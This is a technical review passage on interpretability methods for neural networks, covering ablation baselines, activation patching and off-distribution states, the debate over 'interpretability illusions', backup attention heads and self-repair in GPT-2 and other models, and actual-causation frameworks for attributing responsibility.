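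### Units whose job the constant can do

A constant that keeps performance high can hide units that cause the network's predictions. In the example where y is the larger of h1 and h2, both units have an optimal loss of zero because replacing either one with 1 leaves y unchanged on every input. Yet when h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, the output is 1 because of h1, and setting h1 to zero would change it. Li and Janson's definition is correct for the question they ask, since y never varies and the network needs no information to produce it. But someone who wants to know why y was 1 on that particular input would still need to know about h1.

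The same applies to a unit that does the same thing on every task input. If a head in the year task always signals that two digits should come next, a constant can replace its output perfectly. The head would then score zero, even if setting its output to zero would ruin every answer. To reveal its role, a researcher would have to include prompts that call for something other than a year.

Mean replacement shares this second weakness because it keeps a unit's usual contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found in preliminary tests on reasoning models that the practical versions of mean replacement often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It therefore uses zeroing, claims only that a head is necessary under complete removal, and leaves optimal ablation to future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zeroing for its main experiments and repeats them with mean replacement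 as a check.

Li and Janson also acknowledge that fitted constants may activate mechanisms the network didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads on the name task that can take over when other heads stop working.

Changing the replacement value doesn't solve the problem of finding such backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), rankings based on ablating one head at a time identified backups with an AUC of 0.60 for zeroing, 0.75 for mean replacement, 0.69 for resampling and 0.70 for random values with matching mean and spread. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four methods. The paper didn't test optimal constants, but overdetermination would affect them too.

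For some purposes it doesn't matter if the remaining network compensates. Li and Janson also replaced the last-token outputs of all attention layers after a given layer with fitted constants, to find out when that token already holds enough information for the prediction. In GPT-2 XL the loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48. This test measures what the rest of the network can do, so it makes sense to use the most favourable constants.

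### When to use a donor input

A donor input is more suitable when the question concerns a contrast between two inputs, as with the Colosseum prompts. In the year task, researchers isolate the units that handle the size of the year by changing the first year to one ending in "01", so that every two-digit completion is equally valid. Optimal ablation measures the value of all the information a unit provides about the task inputs, so it can't separate the comparison of years from other information that varies between prompts.

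*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared donor inputs with two of the alternatives. It used a gradient approximation to find circuits with each kind of replacement value. The score was the gap between each circuit's logit difference and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so zero is perfect.

| Model and task | Average | Optimal constant | Donor input |
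|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Donor inputs did best in all three cases, but the evaluation also used donor inputs, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this advantage. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the selected connections directly. On that model, the AUC was 0.78 for averages, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for donor inputs.

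None of these results comes from a full test of optimal ablation. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants before searching for circuits instead of doing both together. They also fitted the constants to the task's correct answers, whereas Li and Janson use the model's own predictions. Even so, the results give little reason to expect an optimal constant to improve on an average when combined with a fast approximation. Larger models require such an approximation because exact optimal ablation becomes too slow.

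Some questions have no suitable donor. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so copying activations position by position would give "city" the activation for "a". Such mismatches can greatly increase the loss under resampling. In the year task, where all prompts follow one template, a circuit from the search had a loss of 0.056 under resampling. In the name task, which has several templates, the loss was 1.779. With optimal constants, the losses were 0.029 and 0.176.

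What Li and Janson call spoofing can also be useful evidence. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares deletion with swaps between matched prompts when GPT-2 small recalls facts. The first layer's MLP ranked highest with swaps, zeroing and mean replacement. For this MLP and another group of units that the paper examines closely, swaps had a larger effect than either kind of deletion, though how much larger depended on the deletion method. The paper takes the difference as a sign that these units carry content specific to the fact. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit can make the network answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" needs to measure the effect of inserting the wrong information.

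## Alternative states the network would never reach

The spoofing that Li and Janson describe can occur when a replacement value clashes with the activations of other units. Even a value copied from a run on a donor input can clash, because the units around it keep their values from a different run, and the network may never produce the two together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied how such off-distribution states arise and when they lead to a wrong explanation.

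### How patching leaves the natural range

Suppose that over all ordinary inputs, the activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the patched states. Any other convex region lacks some combinations of individually normal values, and patching enough pairs of inputs will eventually produce one of them.

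They also measured the effect of three common interventions on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that describes a layer's activity with a few active features. They replaced states of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a change of coordinates, so that copying some of the new coordinates from a donor changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They tested a variant that also learns how many coordinates to copy, on a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights.

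Grant and colleagues paired each altered state with the natural state it was meant to imitate. They then measured the earth mover's distance between the two groups, which is roughly how far the points in one group must move on average to match the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than when natural states were compared with each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

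### Divergence that later layers ignore

An unnatural state is harmless to many claims if the next layer can't tell it from a natural one. In the two-unit network y = h1 + 2·h2, changing the state from (3, 1) to (5, 0) leaves y at 5, even if no ordinary input produces (5, 0). In general, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

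The null-space of a weight matrix W is the set of changes to its input that leave its output the same. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the computation after a given layer, and call a change behaviourally null if it leaves the final output the same for every state in a chosen set. A later layer's output may also depend only on the sign of a value. Patching in a smaller positive number can then create a new combination of activations without affecting the output.

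Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. The change from (3, 1) to (5, 0) doesn't matter to a claim about y, but it would invalidate a claim about how much h1 contributes to y. A researcher may also want to push a unit outside its usual range to check that later layers ignore it.

### The right answer by the wrong route

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how an intervention can support a false hypothesis. Its state is four numbers, h1 to h4, which feed three units:

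u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two kinds of input.

Suppose a researcher believes the network recognises class A by a single direction, the difference between the average A state and the average B state. The averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). If the hypothesis is right, adding this difference to a B state should make the network predict A through the same computation it normally uses for A.

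| State | h1, h2, h3, h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

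The network now outputs A in both cases, which appears to confirm the hypothesis, but one of the two results depends on a dormant pathway. This is a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when an intervention activates it. For the first kind of B, the whole score comes from u3, which is zero on every ordinary input and so can't be how the network recognises A. The second kind changes class through u1, which ordinary A inputs also use.

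Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The answer is no longer A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But in both cases the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A states, and its score is zero, so the network doesn't classify the average of its own A states as A. The answer could equally have changed because the mixture averages two kinds of A that the network detects separately. The result also shows that a mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural.

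A dormant pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. An extended version of the example adds a third class, C, and a context value, c. The scores are u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3 for A, 0.25 for B, and u3 + c − 1 for C. In the patched B state of the first kind, A ties with B at 0.25 and wins by the network's tie rule, but C wins once c exceeds 0.75. In the unpatched states, C wins only if c exceeds 1.25. Experiments with small values of c would never reveal this difference. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

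### A penalty for unnatural states

Ordinary DAS training rewards only the right output, so it has no reason to avoid dormant pathways. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that Grant had introduced in earlier work:

total loss = output loss + ε · [ ½·|ĥ − h\*|² − ½·cos(ĥ, h\*) ].

Here ĥ is the patched state, and h\* is the average of natural states that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. The first term in the brackets penalises distance from h\*, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as h\*. The number ε sets the strength of the penalty.

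In the 7-billion-weight model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, the share of patched runs with the predicted output. The researchers also tested a modified penalty that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal, using it in place of the output loss. On artificial data with ten classes, two relevant dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

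The penalty also helped when a network trained on one group of classes was tested on another. Across 30 training runs, higher divergence went with lower accuracy on the new classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in it. The runs also differed in whether they used the penalty, so this correlation doesn't prove that divergence itself lowered accuracy.

The method needs natural states with the right properties to serve as targets. The language-model dataset contained few of them, so the researchers had to generate extra text. An average can also be a bad target. In the two-class example, the penalty would pull patched states towards (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmless divergence from harmful divergence, that the penalty reduces both, and that it isn't guaranteed to remove dormant pathways.

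### A direction that borrows its effect

Dormant pathways were already the subject of a dispute about patching along a single direction. Such a patch replaces only the part of a state that lies along a direction v of length 1:

patched state = actual state + (v·donor − v·actual) · v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the patched direction v can be the sum of two directions, one that varies with the input but is ignored by later layers, and one that stays constant on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Patching along v turns variation in the first into a change in the second.

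One example network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes y = 2·h2 + h3. Since h2 is always 0, the network copies x to the output through h3. In the actual run x is 1, and in the donor run x is 5.

| Direction of the patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two patches both give the donor's answer but create unnatural states, since h1 and h3 are equal on every ordinary input. This is harmless for (1, 0, 5) because the output doesn't depend on h1. But the effect of (3, 2, 1) comes from h2, which is always zero in ordinary runs.

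The MLP layers of a transformer have many directions that could form such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task with John and Mary to find two directions that encode which name came first. One was in the MLP of layer 8, for which the earlier analysis of the task found no significant role, and the other was in the full hidden state after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation doesn't use. For the full hidden state, this was the part that the three main name-copying heads don't use to direct their attention.

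| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the full hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the ignored part, while the direction in the full hidden state keeps most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the original answer, and replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers even yielded a more effective direction. A successful patch in the MLP is therefore not evidence that the network learned to store name positions there.

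Makelov and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that seemed to play little part in recalling them. They show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect, scoring below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work by opening a new pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

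### The objection to calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that h3, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also fails the test. The h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch that uses only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of the effect.

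This calculation depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they say it would strengthen it. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h3 passes. The misleading combination of h1 and h2 also passes, because the network has only one output and both directions leave the same remainder once rescaled. The example therefore can't show whether the test is fair. Makelov and colleagues call its labels artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can swap the misleading direction with h3.

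The objection's general point still holds. Nothing in training keeps ordinary variation out of the directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction can have a large part that those layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They would conclude that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because only 4.2% of answers changed. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in the name task is about 3.5, which is far from a tie, so a reduction of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and that three components with this much influence would together reliably change the answer.

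The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger than that of the name task. Makelov and colleagues trained each factual recall direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only return the donor's answer for that pair. In the name task, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name task, patching the full hidden state changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, while patching the MLP did so in 4%. The two groups therefore agree on where the network stores the information but disagree on what to call the small effect in the MLP.

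### Changing a unit through the input

One way to avoid impossible states is to leave the network's internal values alone and change its input until the chosen unit switches off. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, does this in small networks. At each step, the method finds the smallest change to the input that lowers all the chosen units at the same rate:

change in input = J⁺u,

where J contains the rates at which the chosen units respond to each input number, u is the equal decrease in their activations, and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which picks the smallest suitable change. If an equal decrease is impossible, the formula gives the closest available one. The unmodified network then recomputes everything from the new input. Konuk's sampler also changes only the inputs, but it draws new states at random, whereas Bleher's method aims to suppress particular units.

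Bleher's networks have seven or eight hidden neurons and classify points (x, y) by quadrant. In one that Bleher built by hand, a first-layer neuron R equals x when x is positive, and another, U, equals y when y is positive. In the upper right quadrant, a second-layer neuron Q equals R + U. At (2, 2), R and U are both 2, so Q is 4. Setting Q to zero directly leaves R and U at 2, a combination that no input could produce. Bleher's method instead moves the point to (0, 0), where Q is zero but R and U are zero too.

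Any change in the output is now an effect of all three neurons, not Q alone. Bleher maps which neurons change when others are suppressed, and these maps include links from Q back to R and U, although the network has no such connections. In this network's map for each quadrant, four of the ten links run from a neuron to one it feeds directly, four run backwards, and two connect neurons in the same layer.

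Some units can't be suppressed together. In the other hand-built network, two neurons' activations add up to 2 on some inputs, so lowering one raises the other. When Bleher tries to suppress both, the method leaves those inputs unchanged.

The maps mostly agree with standard circuit searches on direct connections. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit contained every direct link on Bleher's map. But untrained networks produced maps similar in size to those of trained networks, so a large map isn't a sign of learned structure. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of neurons, which limits the method to small networks for now. Applying it to text would also be difficult because a sentence can't change gradually from one word to another.

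### Whether the state has to be natural

A state can be "natural" in two senses. Bleher accepts any state that some input could produce, even an input unlike the training data. Grant and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing altered states with those that actual data produce. They consider a divergence potentially harmful unless later layers ignore it, though they think large test sets are enough for many practical purposes. Wu and colleagues see no problem with an intervention that reveals unused causal structure. Christopher Potts is an author of both the Grant and Wu papers, so their views may be less opposed than they sound.

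Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. To explain why a network gave a particular answer, a researcher can rule out pathways that were inactive in the actual run. In the copying network, h2 was zero and contributed nothing to the output. But a researcher who wants to know whether editing a layer could change an answer must consider h2, because the edit could activate it.

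Requiring natural states is too strict, even for explaining a particular answer. In Bleher's network, Q equals R + U throughout the upper right quadrant, so natural states from that quadrant can't show whether the output depends on Q or directly on R and U. Setting Q to zero while keeping R and U at 2 would distinguish these possibilities because it creates an impossible state in which Q no longer equals R + U. The patch along h3 also created an impossible state, and it correctly showed how the network copies its input.

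A more workable requirement is to check whether an intervention activates anything that stays inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues suggest recording which units switch on or off, which would have exposed u3 in the two-class example. This check is less certain to work in a large model. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP can spread over thousands of neurons, so a patch along it might move each neuron only slightly and keep them all within their usual ranges.

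## Backup attention heads: when removing a cause changes nothing

When a researcher ablates one unit and lets the rest of the network respond, other units may compensate for the loss. A removal test then gives the ablated unit a score near zero, even though it caused the prediction in the actual run. The best-known case is the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed head by head.

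### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects to make sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 of these sentences, the correct name (here "Mary") had a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The network therefore almost always chooses the correct name of the two.

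They described a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other:

1. Heads at the second "John" detect that this name has appeared before and pass on its earlier position.
2. Four heads at the last word, "to", pick up this signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy the name to the output.

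Two further heads work against the name movers by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. They gave one head its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, kept every other attention head at its actual value, and measured the change in logit difference. The three name movers, in layers 9 and 10 of a network with layers numbered 0 to 11, made the largest positive contributions. They also applied each head's weights to the representation of a name. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

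### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to output.

The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, so the network still strongly preferred "Mary".

They repeated path patching on the damaged network and found that heads with small contributions in the intact network had become the main contributors. They selected the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the name movers even in the intact network. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The cut-off for including a head, an effect of 2%, was arbitrary.

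The two opposing heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to raise it. Some of the recovery therefore came from weaker opposition rather than from backup heads.

Backups also make it harder to tell whether a circuit is complete. One test ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the resulting logit difference with the full network's. The 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46, while a smaller circuit without the backup or opposing heads came within 0.1. The smaller circuit scores better on this test even though it lacks the heads that keep the network working when the name movers are removed.

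Wang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit with the network after removing the same set of heads, K, from both:

incompleteness(K) = | F(circuit without K) − F(network without K) |,

where F is the average logit difference. When K is the three name movers, the smaller circuit fails but the network doesn't, so the gap is large. The 26-head circuit had small gaps when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to K one by one, to make the gap as large as possible, reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So even this circuit can behave very differently from the network once certain heads are missing.

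### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Backups can therefore develop without dropout, though it may still contribute to them in GPT-2.

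McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts and measured the logit of the network's top prediction. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit when everything else stays as it was in the actual run. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need.

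"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

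Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train the model Pythia-1B. Their target outcome was the correct next token, and they defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablation even raised the correct token's logit. An average over many tokens is therefore a poor estimate of how much a head mattered for one prediction.

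Some self-repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final hidden state by a number S that is proportional to the size of that state. This step is called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so S drops to a new value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

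Suppose the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect was 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the expected 0.5 drop disappears even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. A small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel the outputs of earlier components also contribute, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

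Cancellation between layers is also common in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

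Such cancellation can look like self-repair. If one layer adds x to a logit and the next subtracts 0.3x in response, removing the first layer lowers the logit by only 0.7x. The formula above then gives a self-repair of 0.3x, even though nothing has replaced the missing layer.

Patrawala and colleagues also deleted a layer's contribution from the next layer's input. In some cases, mostly in early layers, the next layer then wrote something in the same direction as the missing contribution, as a backup would. They caution that this intervention creates states that don't occur in ordinary use, and that the response may be unrelated to the normal cancellation.

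### Two rocks and one bottle

Most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies two old philosophical objections to this idea. The first is that it misses redundant causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still shatters if we remove either rock, so neither counts as a cause, as in the earlier examples of overdetermination.

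Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

In such cases, Mueller writes, ordinary ablation finds the active cause but misses the backup until a researcher removes the active cause. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, removing the active unit changes nothing, so ablation misses the active cause too. In GPT-2 small, path patching revealed the name movers because it kept the other heads from responding. If the other heads had been free to respond, ablating all three name movers would have suggested that they hardly mattered.

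As for simultaneous overdetermination, Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several units support the same answer, their effects usually add up, and removing one causes a drop that a researcher can measure. The drop can be very small, though, if a later step saturates. Suppose two units each add 4 to z, and the output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

| Units intact | z | Output |
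|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing one unit lowers the output by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.5. A search that ignores effects below 0.05 would discard both units.

Mueller recommends testing groups of units, and also activating normally inactive units to see whether the behaviour appears. More varied inputs also help distinguish units. A neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms may both promote the names of countries. They may look interchangeable until a prompt involves only one of the subjects.

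Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. A search that finds most of the units could then still miss whole types of mechanism, because its omissions would be systematic.

### The boulder and the hiker

The other objection concerns chains of causes, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

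Two units are enough to reproduce this. Let

h2 = h1, y = 1 + h2 − h1,

and let h1 = 1, so that h2 and y are also 1. Setting h2 to 0 changes y to 0. Setting h1 to 0 also makes h2 zero, and y stays at 1. So h2 depends on h1 and y depends on h2, but y doesn't depend on h1.

Mueller cites a condition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantees transitivity. Every path from the first variable to the last must pass through the middle one, and the first must be able to produce every value of the middle one. Single neurons and heads seldom form such a bottleneck, because information has many routes through a layer. A layer's whole hidden state may form one, but it is too complicated to interpret as a single unit.

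A circuit search that keeps only units with a clear effect on the output can therefore leave out the steps that produced an important unit. Mueller's case study re-examined a circuit that Marks and colleagues published in 2024. The circuit describes how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1 to 3, and its units are features from sparse autoencoders. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming connections, so the circuit didn't show how the network computes it.

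Mueller repeated the search using this feature's activation as the target outcome instead of the logit difference between two answers. The new circuit contains a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2. Another chain leads from a feature that responds to all commas to one that responds only to commas in lists of numbers.

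This is only one example, and Mueller assigned the feature labels by hand. It also doesn't show that the network's answer was independent of the added features, which may have had small effects that fell below the original search's cut-off.

But keeping every local dependency would soon make the circuit too large to understand. The new circuit already includes features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the network counts. Mueller suggests keeping some local dependencies and using varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

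### Holding the backups still

The Hydra effect led McGrath and colleagues to ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggested looking for an answer in Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation. In this theory, C can be a cause of an outcome that would still have occurred without C. It is enough that the outcome depends on C when we hold certain other variables at chosen values. These variables and their values form a contingency.

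In a simplified example, a backup head B switches on only when the name mover head N is off, and the network answers "Mary" if either is on. In the actual run, N is on and B is off. Switching N off turns B on, so the answer stays the same. But if we hold B off and then switch N off, the network no longer answers "Mary", so this theory counts N as a cause. It doesn't count B as a cause, because B was off and switching it on wouldn't have changed the answer.

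As with neuron Q in Bleher's network, the test requires a state that cannot occur in ordinary runs, because a backup is active in every natural state without the name mover.

Path patching already applies one contingency by freezing all the other heads at their actual values. That works for the name movers but not for heads earlier in the circuit, so in general a researcher has to find out which units to freeze. For example, the heads that detect the repeated "John" influence the output mainly through later heads, and freezing all the later heads would make the detectors look irrelevant. To measure the detectors' importance, a researcher would have to freeze the backup heads and let the name movers respond.

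### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no theory into a score in 2004. As Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, summarise it,

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the number of other variables that must move away from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. If several contingencies work, the one with the fewest changes sets k.

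If three heads are each sufficient for the answer, we have to switch off two of them before the answer depends on the third. So k is 2 and each head has a responsibility of 1/3, although removing any one of them has no effect. The table adds the two three-unit networks from the discussion of joint lesions:

| The network succeeds if these are intact | Effect of removing units 1, 2, 3 singly | Responsibility of units 1, 2, 3 |
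|---|---|---|
| Any of the three units | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Unit 1 and at least one of units 2 and 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Unit 1, or both units 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

The networks in the last two rows have identical Shapley values but differ in responsibility. The name mover N in the simplified example has a responsibility of 1 because the contingency leaves B at its actual value, so k is 0.

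Real heads can partly fail, so a researcher has to decide how large a change counts as losing the outcome. In the name task, the outcome could be that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", or that the difference between their logits stays above 3. The second would usually require fewer changes to other heads, which would give a head more responsibility for the same computation.

Whether a head counts as a cause also depends on the version of the theory. Halpern's modified definition from 2015 allows a contingency to hold variables only at their actual values. N still counts as a cause under this definition, because the contingency held B at its actual value of 0. But when three heads are each sufficient for the answer, none of them is a cause alone. The cause is the set of all three, since the answer is lost only when all three are changed.

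### The cost of finding a contingency

In a search for actual causes under the modified definition, each unit can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or respond freely. With n units this gives about 3^n combinations, or 2.5 trillion for the 26 heads of the name circuit and about 5 × 10^68 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each combination needs its own run of the network, and units with continuous activations also have many possible alternative values.

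Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, search this space without testing every combination. Their variables are yes-or-no features of an input. In one example, the features describe a loan applicant: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. Causal rules connect the features, and a neural network computes a risk score from all five. The applicant scores 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk.

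The rules determine the network's inputs in each test. Given this applicant's background conditions, changing high income to "no" also changes high expenses to "no" and leaves the other features unchanged. If we instead hold high expenses at its actual value, the same change to income removes the negative cashflow and creates unsecured exposure.

For each candidate cause, the algorithm starts with the roles of all other features undecided. It then calculates a lower and an upper bound on the risk score that cover every possible contingency, which is called bound propagation. To carry the bounds through the causal rules, it replaces logic with arithmetic. The rule "a and b" becomes a·b, for instance, which is correct for 0 and 1 and also works for ranges in between. The bounds then pass through the network layer by layer, with three possible results:

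- If the lower bound is at least 0.5, no contingency in the group changes the classification, and the algorithm discards them all.
- If the upper bound is below 0.5, every contingency in the group changes the classification, so the candidate passes the test.
- If 0.5 lies between the bounds, the algorithm picks an undecided feature, creates one group in which it is fixed and one in which it is free, and calculates new bounds for each.

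This splitting and discarding is called branch and bound. The algorithm tries small candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so every cause it reports is minimal. The bounds can be too wide, which slows the search, but they never exclude a possible score, so a completed search finds all the minimal causes.

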